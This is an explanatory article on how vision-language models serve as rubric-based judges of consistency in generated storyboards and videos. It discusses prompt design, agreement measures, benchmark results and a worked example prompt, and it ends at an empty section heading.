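# Vision-language models as rubric-based judges of generated image sequences

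## What a rubric-based visual judge does

A rubric-based visual judge is a vision-language model (VLM) that scores or compares the output of an image or video generator. A VLM takes images and text as input and answers in text. The judge follows a rubric, which is a set of written instructions that specify what to look at and what each score means. Researchers use such judges on storyboards, image edits and videos because generators produce far more images than people have time to rate.

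Suppose a model generates four pictures for a short story. In the first, a woman in a blue dress enters a museum gallery. In the second, she leans over a display case. The third shows her from the far side of the room, and the fourth is a close-up with a doorway behind her. She has no reason in the story to change clothes or leave the gallery. To judge whether the pictures show the same woman in the same room, a person would compare her face, hair and dress, then the walls and doors, and would not mark the pictures down because the camera had moved.

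*CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that draws storyboards from stories, uses separate VLM prompts to judge different aspects of visual consistency. One prompt gives the model two frames that should show the same character and covers only the face. Other prompts cover clothing, hair and body, the architecture of the room, and movable props. The face prompt lists features to compare, such as the eyes, nose, jawline and skin tone, and differences to ignore, such as camera angle, expression and lighting.

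The rubric is the full set of written instructions. A criterion is one aspect that the judge scores separately, such as the face, and a level description is the sentence that defines a single score. In the face rubric of Mondal and colleagues, 5 means that all visible facial features match, and 3 means that at least half match while others differ or are unclear. If the face is out of view in either frame, the judge should return "null". The two lowest levels are nearly the same, since 2 means that fewer than half of the features match and 1 means that most do not match. Other rubrics are less detailed. *Coherence-Oriented Dream Scene Visualisation* (2026), on a system that draws a dream as four pictures, describes only the two ends of its 1–5 scale for each picture, which leaves the meaning of a 3 to the model.

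Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, wrote the exchange with a judge as a function:

f(I, O, C*) = (rationale, score)

Here I is the instruction, O is the generated image, and C* is the set of conditions that the generator had to meet, such as a text prompt, a style or a photograph of the subject. The judge returns a rationale in ordinary language and then a score. A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, so a score at the end can depend on the reasoning before it. Many prompts also specify a fixed data format, usually JSON, so that a program can collect the scores. None of this requires training, so the same model can judge faces with one prompt and windows with another.

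### Why image similarity is not enough

Older automatic measures compute a number from two images without written criteria. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure at the same positions in both images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) makes a similar comparison using features from a neural network. *Mind-the-Glitch* (Eldesokey, Cvejic and colleagues, 2025) points out that both assume the object sits in the same place in each picture. When the camera crosses the gallery, almost every pixel changes even though the gallery is the same. The measures make more sense when there is a true frame from nearly the same viewpoint to compare against. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether video models remember a scene, uses them this way.

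CLIP and DINO avoid the alignment problem. Each is a neural network that turns a whole image into one list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. CLIP was trained on images with captions, while DINO was trained on images alone. Both are still used for sequences. *Memento* (2026), a paper on long video generation, scores background consistency by the average CLIP similarity of neighbouring frames. Its score for subject consistency combines the DINO similarity of neighbouring frames with the similarity of each frame to the first.

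Reducing each image to one list of numbers loses detail. Ku and colleagues note that CLIP similarity cannot distinguish between subjects with similar descriptions, which would include two dark-haired women in blue dresses. DINO is more sensitive to differences within a class, but both scores also rise for reasons unrelated to identity. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) lists background, colour palette, lighting, viewpoint and typical pose among these reasons, and warns that a generator that has memorised its training pictures can score very high while failing to place the subject in a new setting. In the museum story, such a measure would favour four near-copies of the first picture over four correct views of the same room. *Track, Inpaint, Resplat* (2025), which presents a method for building 3D models of a given subject, reports the better DINO score for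 its method but still concludes that DINO similarity is not the most suitable measure for the task. It therefore adds VLM scores of identity preservation.

A prompt can at least tell a VLM that the camera has moved and that pose does not count, but the VLM may still miss the changes that do count. A GPT-4o judge did badly in a direct test of this. Eldesokey and colleagues took pairs of pictures of the same subject and had an image model repaint one region of the subject in each, so that they knew what share of the subject had changed. On 100 such pairs, which they checked by hand, they computed the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the share left intact, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. CLIP reached −0.005, DINO 0.120 and the GPT-4o judge 0.091. On pictures from three real generators, with the faulty regions marked by hand, the GPT-4o judge reached 0.073.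 It gave most pairs between 75 and 95 points out of 100, regardless of the amount of damage. Shan and Yin (2026), in *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric*, ran the same kind of test with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and found a correlation of 0.003.

So a VLM judge is not automatically better than a similarity measure. The tests are narrow, though. Both teams asked for one overall score instead of one score per criterion, and both judges are old models by the standards of late 2026. The teams also tested the scores against the area of the repainted region, so a small wrong logo counted for less than a broad patch that was slightly off. Most people would not weigh the two that way. The teams' own measures did much better (0.582 for Eldesokey and colleagues, 0.674 for Shan and Yin), but the teams had trained them on pairs made by the same repainting procedure. The results are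 good evidence that a single overall score can be insensitive to local changes, but they don't show how well a current model does with a separate rubric for each criterion.

### Early work, 2023 and 2024

The practice dates from the release of GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used VLM, in autumn 2023. That October, *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the model struggled to spot fine differences between two similar images, the skill most needed for comparing frames. A month later, *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had it grade generated images out of 100, with 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity and 30 for the accuracy of objects. When it chose between two images, its choices matched people's in 53% of cases, against 33% for random answers. *VIEScore* (Ku and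 colleagues, 2023) followed in December and covers seven image generation and editing tasks. A later revision reported a rank correlation of about 0.4 between GPT-4o and human raters, close to the 0.45 among the raters themselves, though GPT-4o did worse on edits than on new images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose title uses another name for a VLM, multimodal large language model, compared scoring, pair comparison and the ranking of whole batches. GPT-4V agreed with people on 77% of pairs when ties were left out, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with theirs. The items were mostly written answers about images, so these results are only indirect evidence about judging generated images. Later benchmarks, surveyed in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), cover generation tasks and video. Newer models have replaced all of these judges,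 so the figures from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, but the prompt formats are still used.

### Four tasks

Studies of visual judges cover four different tasks, often under the same name.

Frame comparison means scoring how well two frames of one sequence agree on stated criteria, as in the face prompt of Mondal and colleagues. *DynaVieW* (2026) extends the idea to more than two images at once. Its judge receives all the pictures that should show a given character and answers whether they do, and a storyboard's score is the share of positive answers.

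In single-output scoring, also known as pointwise scoring, the judge scores one output without seeing competing ones. The judge in *Coherence-Oriented Dream Scene Visualisation* first rates each of the four pictures alone, on its dreamlike quality, its match to the description, its beauty and the presence of a human figure doing something. Because the judge sees only one picture per call, all four could earn full marks even if each showed a different person. In another call, the judge sees all four together and assesses whether they tell a visual story and whether the emotion develops. This is still single-output scoring, with the whole sequence as the output.

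In pairwise choice, a judge picks the better of two outputs made for the same task. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a judge two edits that different generators made from the same instruction, then turn many such choices into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess. They found these choices more consistent and closer to human preference than pointwise scores.

Reference-guided scoring compares an output with an image that the judge should take as correct. In one *VIEScore* task, the generator receives photographs of two objects and must produce a new picture containing both. The judge receives the photographs and the result, and scores the result out of 10 on its match with the text, its likeness to the first object and its likeness to the second. In a separate call, the judge receives only the result and scores its naturalness and freedom from distortion. The overall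 score is the square root of the product of the lowest scores from the two calls. If the first call gives 9, 8 and 3 and the second gives 8 and 9, the overall score is √(3 × 8), or about 4.9. The low score for likeness to the second object makes this much lower than the average of the five scores, which is 7.4.

Comparing frames with each other can reveal a mismatch, but identifying the faulty image requires a reference. If the woman's dress is blue in the first picture and green in the third, the comparison doesn't show which picture is wrong. If the story called for a red dress and both frames show a blue one, the clothing score is a perfect 5 because the frames match.

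Frame comparison and pairwise choice are the easiest tasks to confuse, because both put two images in front of the judge. In frame comparison, the judge checks whether two frames from the same sequence show the same thing, while in pairwise choice it picks the better of two competing images. Two frames can be blurred and badly drawn yet agree perfectly on face, dress and room, and two fine pictures from rival generators can show entirely different women without either being at fault. Swapping the frames should not change a consistency score, but swapping two competing images should reverse the judge's answer, for example from "the first" to "the second".

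The human studies in *CANVAS* illustrate the difference. In one, three experts scored pairs of frames with the same rubrics as the VLM, so the judge's scores can be checked directly against theirs. In the other, fifteen annotators saw two storyboards of the same story side by side and, for each criterion, chose A, B or a tie. We can learn from their votes which system people prefer, but not whether a judge was right to give a particular pair of faces a 4. For the same reason, a VLM that reliably picks the better of two edits may still miss a window that has vanished between two frames, which can only be tested with pairs of frames.

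### Measures of agreement

Much of the evidence on judges takes the form of a correlation or an agreement coefficient. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similarly two raters order the same items. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank four generators 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. One swap between neighbours costs 0.2 here, so correlations over a handful of generators deserve caution. Li and colleagues, for example, compare their ranking with a leaderboard built from human votes, and eleven generators appear in both. Spearman's measure also ignores the level of the scores. A judge that adds one point to every picture keeps a perfect correlation with people. Pearson correlation,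 which many papers report instead, uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, but it is equally blind to a constant shift.

For verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two judges agree. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

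Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 pairs of frames and agree on 84. If each passed pairs at random at that rate, both would pass a pair with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Kappa is low because the judges hardly agree on which pairs are faulty, which is what the check is meant to find. Both pass 82 pairs and both fail only 2, while each fails 8 that the other passes.

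Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the two judges above it is about 0.12. Alpha also works with ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and with missing ratings, which suits rubrics that allow a null. Ku and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.4 among the human raters whose scores served as their standard, so people disagree about generated images too. The raters can also be repeated runs of one judge. Li and colleagues ran a judge five times on the same inputs and treated each run as a rater, so alpha measured repeatability, which is how consistently a judge gives the same answer to the same input, whether or not that answer is correct.

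## Writing a prompt that compares two frames

Suppose the woman in the museum story walks to the far end of the gallery, and the next picture looks back from there. Even if that picture is correct, the display case will look smaller, one wall will be out of view and a doorway will have appeared. A frame-comparison prompt has to help the judge tell these expected changes from mistakes. Si and colleagues wrote such a prompt for SceneMemBench and published its wording, along with a check of the scores against human judgments. It is a good example to study because almost every sentence in it guards against a particular error.

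SceneMemBench tests models that generate a video of a place while a user steers the camera. Its VLM-judged part has 60 cases. Each has a starting image, a description of the scene and a series of camera actions that move away from the opening view and later bring the same part of the scene back into view. Eight models generated a video for every case, for a total of 480 videos. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares the first frame of a video (A) with a later frame (B) in which the earlier scene should reappear.

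The cases cover four camera movements, with 15 cases for each. In a reversed rotation, the camera turns away and then reverses the turn. In a full rotation, it turns 360 degrees on the spot. After either movement, B should show the same view as A. In the other two movements, the camera also travels, so B should show the same place from a new position. For "forward and look back", it moves ahead, then turns about 180 degrees to face its starting point. For a new-viewpoint revisit, it moves elsewhere and turns until something from the first view reappears. Si and colleagues wrote twelve questions, one per criterion for each movement, all with the same general instructions and scale.

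### The frames and the camera movement

The judge receives frames A and B and a third image that shows them side by side. The side-by-side image probably makes it easier for the model to match parts of A to parts of B. The separate frames are still useful because many VLMs shrink large images before processing them, so the side-by-side image alone could lose detail. The instructions include a note that the third image only repeats the other two, which should keep the judge from treating it as extra evidence.

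Each question includes the expected camera movement. Without this information, a judge could mark down a correct look-back view because left and right have changed places, or reward a picture that looks just like A when the camera should be facing the other way. The general instructions allow changes in viewpoint, size and occlusion (which objects hide others), as well as parallax (near objects shifting more than distant ones when the camera moves).

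If the prompt states the camera movement, the judge may assume that the camera moved as intended. Si and colleagues therefore tell the judge not to assume that the motion succeeded and not to infer anything outside the frame. If B shows a bare wall where A had a door, the judge should not excuse the missing door by assuming that it is just outside the frame.

If the camera never moves in a video, frame B would be nearly identical to frame A and could earn full marks on both kinds of rotation. Before scoring, a different prompt therefore gives the judge 12 frames spaced evenly through the video and asks only whether the camera visibly moves. Moving objects, flickering light and sudden cuts do not count as camera movement, and the judge may answer "uncertain". The judge should not reject a video for a wrong angle or a changed scene, since the scoring questions cover those. All 480 videos passed,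 and Si and colleagues found no static videos when they reviewed every one themselves, so the result does not show whether the check would catch one.

### One question per criterion

The first of the three criteria, subject consistency, is whether A and B show the same specific place, judging by its main objects and surroundings. The second, appearance fidelity, covers colours, lighting, materials, texture and sharpness on surfaces that both frames show. The third, geometric consistency, covers the layout, including the direction of walls and floors, what is near or far, perspective, and the relative positions of objects.

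The judge answers each question in a separate call that does not include its other answers. This should limit the halo effect, in which a general impression of quality pulls the scores on all criteria together. Otherwise, a judge that has just written that the colours are wrong might also score the layout lower.

The scores separate the subject from the other two criteria. In look-back cases, the video model HY-WorldPlay averaged 0.81 for subject, 0.33 for appearance and 0.29 for geometry. Appearance and geometry are much harder to tell apart, with averages that differ by less than 0.05 for all eight models in the cases where B should show the same view as A. This could mean either that a model that loses the layout of a scene also loses its textures, or that the judge bases both scores on a single impression.

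The wording of the questions may also affect the scores. For full rotations, Si and colleagues tell the judge only in the subject question that a wrong final direction does not by itself mean a different world. In the appearance question, a clear side view of the same place does not count as recovering the requested view, so a camera that stops in the wrong direction lowers the score even if every colour and texture is right. HY-WorldPlay averaged 0.97 for appearance after reversed rotations and 0.38 after full rotations. Its geometry score fell by almost the same amount, while its subject score fell only from 1.00 to 0.81. Poor camera control could explain much of the drop in appearance. A prompt meant to check only whether colours and materials match should leave the viewing direction out of the appearance question.

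A prompt can also separate criteria by listing what the judge should ignore, as in *Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Their method makes invisible changes to a photograph so that video generators fail to animate it properly, and their judge measures how badly the resulting video breaks down. Each prompt covers one criterion and gives a definition, typical faults and a rule against mixing criteria. When the judge scores whether the main subject keeps its identity, it must ignore blur, flicker and warped shapes unless they make the subject unrecognisable. When it scores shape, it must ignore changes in brightness and ordinary blur. These rules settle which criterion covers a fault that could fit two, which separate calls alone do not do.

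The scores suggest that their judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, can judge some criteria separately. When CogVideoX generated videos from photographs with an older form of protection, the judge gave them an average of 4.72 out of 5 for the subject and 2.97 for freedom from artifacts such as noise and grid patterns. It evidently marked the videos down for rendering faults without treating those faults as changes to the subject.

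### When one part should change and another should not

Separate scores matter most when a generator has to change one thing and leave another alone. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) present LociArt, which restyles one region of a video and can, for example, turn a bear into a pencil drawing while leaving the rocks around it untouched. Gemini 3.6 Flash gives one score for the style inside the region and another for the preservation of everything outside it.

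Separate scores for style and preservation show differences that a single score would hide. An existing video editor, VACE-1.3B, scored 0.05 for style and 5.00 for preservation because it changed almost nothing. The commercial system Seedance 2.5 had the opposite problem, scoring 3.98 for style and 2.40 for preservation. A third system, LEAST, scored 2.20 and 4.50. Seedance and LEAST have similar averages, 3.19 and 3.35, although Seedance changes too much and LEAST too little.

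If the judge scores a region, the prompt also has to specify where that region is. A contour drawn on the frame can do this more exactly than words, though drawn marks may influence the scores.

Chen and colleagues also used a judge to filter their training data, and its prompt handles the same conflict differently. GPT-5.5 receives ten images from five moments in a video, with the original and restyled frames for each moment next to each other. It scores five criteria from 1 to 5, and each criterion has its own minimum. Some faults, such as a vanished object, a changed identity or added text, lead to rejection whatever the scores, even if the style is good.

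### A description for every score

In SceneMemBench, the judge answers each question with a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Si and colleagues describe all eleven levels, in roughly these terms:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Almost everything important clearly matches, and nothing contradicts it |
| 0.9 | A strong match nearly everywhere, with small differences |
| 0.8 | Most of the important content matches, with a few gaps |
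| 0.7 | The core of the scene and several large areas match, but differences or gaps are noticeable |
| 0.6 | More matches than not, though a good deal conflicts or lacks support |
| 0.5 | Matches are about as extensive as conflicts and missing evidence |
| 0.4 | One large area matches, but most of the view differs or lacks support |
| 0.3 | Some specific details match, but too few to support the whole view |
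| 0.2 | Only small local details match |
| 0.1 | Only the type of place, the colours or the style are similar |
| 0.0 | Nothing specific matches, or the main content conflicts |

The descriptions should keep the meaning of a 0.6 consistent across pairs of frames. Most of them describe how much of the view matches, so they allow partial credit. Without it, a judge might give a whole street a 0 because of one wrong building.

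The judge might also give too much partial credit, such as a high score for a city where one famous tower matches but the generator has reinvented everything else. The general instructions therefore rule out a high score for the whole scene based on one landmark or a shared style. In new-viewpoint cases, a single matching object typically gets between 0.2 and 0.4 if the judge cannot verify its surroundings, and a lower score for appearance if the surroundings contradict A. Si and colleagues describe this range as a guide and do not enforce it with a program.

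The scale's main weakness is that it treats missing evidence much like a conflict. Suppose that in two pairs, half of B matches A. In the first pair, a pillar hides the other half of B, and in the second, the other half shows the wrong buildings. Both pairs fit the description of 0.5, although only the second contains a known error. The face rubric of Mondal and colleagues avoids this with a null answer for hidden faces. Song and colleagues have the judge mark an unclear case as "uncertain", but the judge must also score it 3 out of 5. In their subject rubric, a 3 otherwise means noticeable inconsistencies in identity, so an average that ignores the "uncertain" mark counts doubt as a moderate fault.

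The two prompts also differ in what the judge should do when it finds nothing wrong. Under Song and colleagues' rules, a video with no clear failure gets a 5, and any other video gets the lowest score that the evidence supports. This suits their purpose, because one obvious failure is enough to spoil a fake video. In a consistency check, however, a judge following these rules would give full marks if it overlooked a missing window. On Si and colleagues' scale, a 1.0 requires positive evidence that almost everything matches. That is the safer default for confirming a match, but it penalises pairs of frames with little in common to compare.

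In 2024, a few prompts for GPT-4V used a much shorter scale of 0, 1 and 2, because on ranges up to 5 or 10 the model avoided extreme scores and tended to give noncommittal ones. Not all newer judges have this problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave HY-WorldPlay the top score for subject after reversed rotations in all 15 cases, for an average of 1.00. A finer scale produces fewer ties between videos, but the extra steps help only if the judge can reliably tell a 0.6 from a 0.7. The descriptions of those two scores differ mainly in whether the problems are "noticeable" or "substantial", and two people could easily disagree about that.

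### Evidence before the score

In Song and colleagues' prompt, the judge must first list up to three observations, each with a frame number or a time, and then base its score only on those. A text label before each frame gives its number and time so that the judge can refer to it. If the judge reports that a hand merges with a cup in frame 25, for example, a person can open that frame to check whether the fault is real.

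A list of faults suits a search for failures better than a comparison of two frames, because it does not show what the judge compared and found to match. An empty list could mean that the frames match or that the judge examined them carelessly. For two frames, it is more informative to name the features in advance and have the judge report on each one, including any it cannot see. Checklists work in a similar way, and with some, the judge must also cite the frames that support each answer.

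*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asks for an explanation instead of a list. It tests whether image and video generators can show unusual uses of tools, such as driving in a nail with a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers a checklist about each result and rates its physical realism and visual quality from 0 to 5, and it must reason before giving each rating. A free explanation can cover things that no one thought to put on a list, but it is harder to verify than a claim about a particular frame. It also needs a place in the output format before the score. If the format has room only for a number, the model may skip the explanation or add it afterwards, when it can no longer affect the score.

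Li and colleagues also tell the judge not to assume missing objects, attributes or actions, and to lower the score if a required element is absent or unclear. Without these rules, a judge that has just read about a book and a nail may report both when the picture shows only the book. But such strict rules may also make the judge score lower than people do. On ordinary tool use, when the instructions left the outcome open, the judge gave the image generator Nano-Banana-2 a score of 3.6 for physical realism, while people gave it 4.4. Most of the judge's other scores are also lower than people's. The gap could also come from the judge model itself.

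### How well the scores matched people's choices

To check their judge, Si and colleagues had two annotators compare videos that different models had made for the same case. The researchers divided the eight videos for each case into four pairs, for a total of 240 pairs. The annotators saw frames A and B from both videos in a pair. For each criterion, they agreed that the left video was better, the right video was better, the two were tied, or they could not tell. The researchers balanced the combinations of models, randomly placed the videos on the left or right, and locked the human answers before revealing the judge's scores.

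The judge itself never compared two videos. Si and colleagues worked out its preferences from the scores that it had already given. If one video had 0.8 for appearance and the other 0.6, they counted this as a preference for the first, and they counted equal scores as a tie. Agreement required an exact match with the human answer. The judge agreed with the annotators on 80.4% of pairs for subject, 77.1% for appearance and 76.3% for geometry. The last figure leaves out eight pairs for which the annotators could not tell. The results vary with the camera movement:

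| Criterion | Reversed rotation | Full rotation | Forward and look back | New-viewpoint revisit | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 76.7% (46 of 60) | 85.0% (51 of 60) | 75.0% (45 of 60) | 85.0% (51 of 60) | 80.4% (193 of 240) |
| Appearance | 81.7% (49 of 60) | 86.7% (52 of 60) | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 81.7% (49 of 60) | 77.1% (185 of 240) |
| Geometry | 80.0% (48 of 60) | 86.7% (52 of 60) | 62.3% (33 of 53) | 74.6% (44 of 59) | 76.3% (177 of 232) |

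The scores come from comparing frames, but the check tests pairwise choices, so it does not show whether a pair of frames that scored 0.7 deserved that score. A direct check would have people score the frames with the same rubric, as the three experts did for Mondal and colleagues.

Many of the choices were probably easy as well. In the cases where B should show the same view as A, average subject scores ran from 0.19 for the weakest model to 0.95 for the strongest. Because the combinations of models were balanced, many pairs must have contained a good video and a very poor one. Agreement could be lower for two videos of similar quality, and developers need that comparison to tell whether a new version of a model is better than the last. The two annotators gave joint answers, so there is no figure for how often two people agree on such pairs.

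The lowest figure in the table is 58.3%, for appearance when the camera looks back. It rests on only 60 pairs, so it has a large sampling error. The standard error of a proportion p from n pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.583 × 0.417 / 60) ≈ 0.064

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 12.5 percentage points, to either side, from roughly 46% to 71%. This includes 50%, the most a judge could expect to reach by flipping a coin. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 60 pairs come from only 15 cases and the four pairs in each case share a starting image.

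The drop is still unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three movements combined, the judge agreed with people on appearance in 150 of 180 pairs, or 83.3%. The 25-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 7 points. Agreement on geometry was also low for look-back cases, at 33 of 53 pairs. The annotators could not tell for the other seven look-back pairs, but the judge scored them anyway.

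### Why opposing views are hard

For example, the camera might face north in the first picture of the museum gallery, then move to the north end, turn around and face south. In the second picture, the wall that was on the left is on the right. The bench that was nearest is the farthest away, and the back of the display case is visible instead of the front. The south wall, which was behind the camera in the first picture, fills the background.

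Much of a correct frame B therefore shows things that could not be seen in frame A. The two views share the floor, parts of the side walls and the objects in between, but they often show different sides of those objects, so a question about how matching surfaces look gives the judge little to compare. Lighting also makes the comparison harder, because a surface that looked bright from one side may be in shadow from the other.

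The rules of the prompt are also harder to apply here. Si and colleagues count missing structures as errors, but they make allowances for objects hidden by distance or by other objects. If the bench has disappeared, the judge has to work out whether the display case would hide it from the new position. To do that, it has to build a rough three-dimensional plan of the room from a single picture. People had trouble with this too. Seven of the eight geometry comparisons that the annotators could not decide were look-back cases.

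Si and colleagues print one look-back pair for which the annotators preferred the right-hand video on all three criteria and the judge preferred it on none. The judge gave both videos 1.0 for subject and 0.9 for geometry, high scores that indicate almost no faults in either video on those criteria. For appearance, it preferred the left-hand video by 0.8 to 0.3. Si and colleagues suggest that frames from between A and B could help. These would show the camera turning and let the judge follow an object from one view to the other.

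### Which choices have been tested

The published tests mostly evaluate complete prompts. The 240 pairs in SceneMemBench test the two frames, the movement statement, the separate questions and the eleven levels together, so the results don't show how removing the side-by-side image or replacing the eleven levels with five would affect agreement with people.

Song and colleagues tested their prompt in more ways, but again as a whole. Thirty people compared sets of three videos made from the same photograph, one without protection and two with different kinds of protection. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with the human rankings on Kendall's tau, a measure based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. The researchers also ran the judge five times on the same videos and gave the prompt to three other models. None of these tests isolates the effect of requiring observations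 before the score. They cite earlier research on judges of written text for that rule, which is reasonable support but does not show that the rule helps with images.

The evidence in *TAILOR* for asking the judge to explain before it scores is of the same kind. Li and colleagues compare the judge's scores with people's, but they do not compare a version that explains with one that does not. In LociArt, the case for scoring style and preservation separately rests on the task, since a system can fail at either one. Chen and colleagues also collected ratings from 20 people, but these compare the editing systems and do not test the judge. The preference for a scale from 0 to 2 came from experience with GPT-4V and is weak guidance for current models.

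A direct test would need no new human labels. A researcher could score the same 480 videos with and without one part of the prompt and see which version agrees with people more often. Detecting a small improvement, however, would take more than the 240 pairs in the human check. Suppose a change to the prompt corrects the judge's answer on 24 of those pairs and makes it wrong on 12. Agreement rises by 12 pairs, or 5 percentage points. If the change made no real difference, the 36 altered answers would split evenly on average, and the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √36, or 6. A difference of 12 is therefore two standard deviations, which is only just convincing.

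### A prompt for a picture story

The same ideas can go into a much shorter prompt. In this version of the museum story, the woman leaves the gallery and waits for a train that afternoon. She should look the same in both pictures, but the place should change. The example uses two separate prompts, neither of which anyone has tested. The first is about the woman:

1. Pictures A and B belong to the same story. A comes first.
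2. The story places the woman in a museum gallery in A and on a railway platform in B. She has not changed her clothes or hair.
3. Does B show the same woman with the same hair and clothes? Ignore the place, camera angle, lighting, pose and facial expression.
4. Compare her face, hair, build and clothes. For each one, describe A, then describe B, then write "match", "small difference", "conflict" or "not visible".
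5. Write "not visible" if either picture hides the feature or shows it too small to compare. Do not guess.
6. Choose a score from your four answers:
   - 3: her face is visible in both pictures, and every visible feature matches.
   - 2: her face is visible in both pictures, nothing conflicts, and there is at least one small difference.
   - 1: one feature conflicts, and it is not her face.
   - 0: her face conflicts, or at least two features conflict.
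   - null: nothing conflicts, but her face is not visible in both pictures.
7. Return JSON with the four comparisons first and the score last.

Line 1 establishes that the pictures are part of one sequence. Without it, the judge might treat them as alternatives and choose the better one.

Line 2, like the camera statement in SceneMemBench, separates planned changes from unplanned ones. The remark about clothes and hair matters because a new outfit in a new place would often be reasonable, and the judge cannot know from the pictures alone that the outfit should stay the same in this story.

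Line 3 contains the question and a list of things to ignore, as in the rules of Song and colleagues. The list includes lighting because a dark platform may make a blue dress look almost black.

Line 4 has the judge give evidence before the score. It names the features so that the judge cannot stop after noticing the dress, and it has the judge describe each picture so that a person can check the answer. If the judge writes that the dress has short sleeves in both pictures when one plainly shows long sleeves, its score deserves little trust.

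Line 5 prevents the judge from filling in hidden details. If B shows the woman from behind, the story suggests that her face is the same, but the picture doesn't show it.

Line 6 gives every combination of answers exactly one score. A high score requires a visible face, because many women could have the same hair and dress, but a conflict counts even if the face is hidden, so a green dress seen from behind still gets a 1. A face that clearly belongs to someone else gets a 0 even if the dress matches perfectly. A program can apply the same rules to the four answers and flag any score that differs from the result.

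Line 7 puts the comparisons before the score in the output as well as in the instructions. It also keeps null separate from 0, so a program can leave hidden faces out of the average.

The second prompt is about the place and goes to the judge in a new call:

1. Describe the place in A and the place in B. Use only what you can see.
2. Could B be another view of the place in A? A new camera angle or new lighting does not make a new place.
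3. Does B show a railway platform? Name the visible objects that support your answer.
4. Answer lines 2 and 3 with "yes", "no" or "unclear".

Line 1 asks the judge to describe the pictures before the prompt mentions a railway or what the story requires. This order cannot fully prevent the later lines from influencing the description, because the model receives the whole prompt before it starts to write. A stricter version would ask for the description in a separate call.

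Line 2 checks whether the generator has reused the gallery. Here the judge could mistake a change of angle for the change the story needs, which is the reverse of the usual danger in frame comparison.

Line 3 catches the opposite fault, where the setting changes but doesn't match the story. Rails or a platform edge would support a "yes", but a bench or a clock could also be in the museum.

Line 4 uses yes-or-no answers because the place has either changed or not, and a scale would add little. The correct result is "no" for line 2 and "yes" for line 3. If the generator copies the first picture, the woman scores a perfect 3 and the answers about the place are reversed. Averaging the two results would hide this failure, so the program should report them separately.

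## Choosing which frames to compare and combining the scores

The prompts for the museum story compare two pictures, but a storyboard may have ten pictures and a video may have hundreds of frames. Someone has to decide which pairs to give the judge and how to combine its scores into one for the whole sequence. A poor choice in either can hide a fault, even if the judge correctly scores every pair it is given.

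### Three ways to pair the frames

Let s(i, j) be the judge's score for frames i and j in a sequence of n frames. A researcher can compare each frame with the first, each frame with the one before it, or every frame with every other:

| Pairing | Average score | Judge calls | Calls for 6 frames | Calls for 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | [s(1,2) + s(1,3) + … + s(1,n)] / (n − 1) | n − 1 | 5 | 39 |
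| Neighbours | [s(1,2) + s(2,3) + … + s(n−1,n)] / (n − 1) | n − 1 | 5 | 39 |
| All pairs | sum of s(i,j) for all i < j, divided by n(n − 1)/2 | n(n − 1)/2 | 15 | 780 |

These counts are for one criterion. Scoring three criteria in separate calls triples them, so comparing all pairs is realistic for a storyboard but rarely for a video. Si and colleagues had the judge score only one pair per video.

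Suppose a red jacket turns gradually blue over six frames. Each frame differs only slightly from the one before, so every neighbouring pair scores 0.9. The scores against the first frame fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and finally 0.5. The neighbour average is 0.9, which suggests a nearly consistent sequence, while the first-frame average is 0.7. A real judge might not detect such small steps, in which case the neighbour average would be 1.0.

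The averages also fail to distinguish between different kinds of fault. In the table below, two jackets of the same colour score 1.0, and a red one against a blue one scores 0.5:

| What happens in six frames | Neighbours | First frame | All pairs | Lowest neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jacket fades from red to blue | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| It switches to blue after frame 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
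| Only frame 1 is blue | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Only frame 4 is blue | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The slow fade and the sudden switch have the same neighbour and first-frame averages, so telling them apart requires the individual scores. The first-frame average also depends heavily on that one frame. In the table, an odd frame lowers it by 0.1 if it comes fourth and by 0.5 if it comes first. The all-pairs average is the same in both cases, and the odd frame can be identified from the individual scores, because it averages 0.5 against the other frames and each of those averages 0.9. Some judges also give extra weight to the first image they see, which is a separate problem from the choice of reference frame.

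### Evidence of drift

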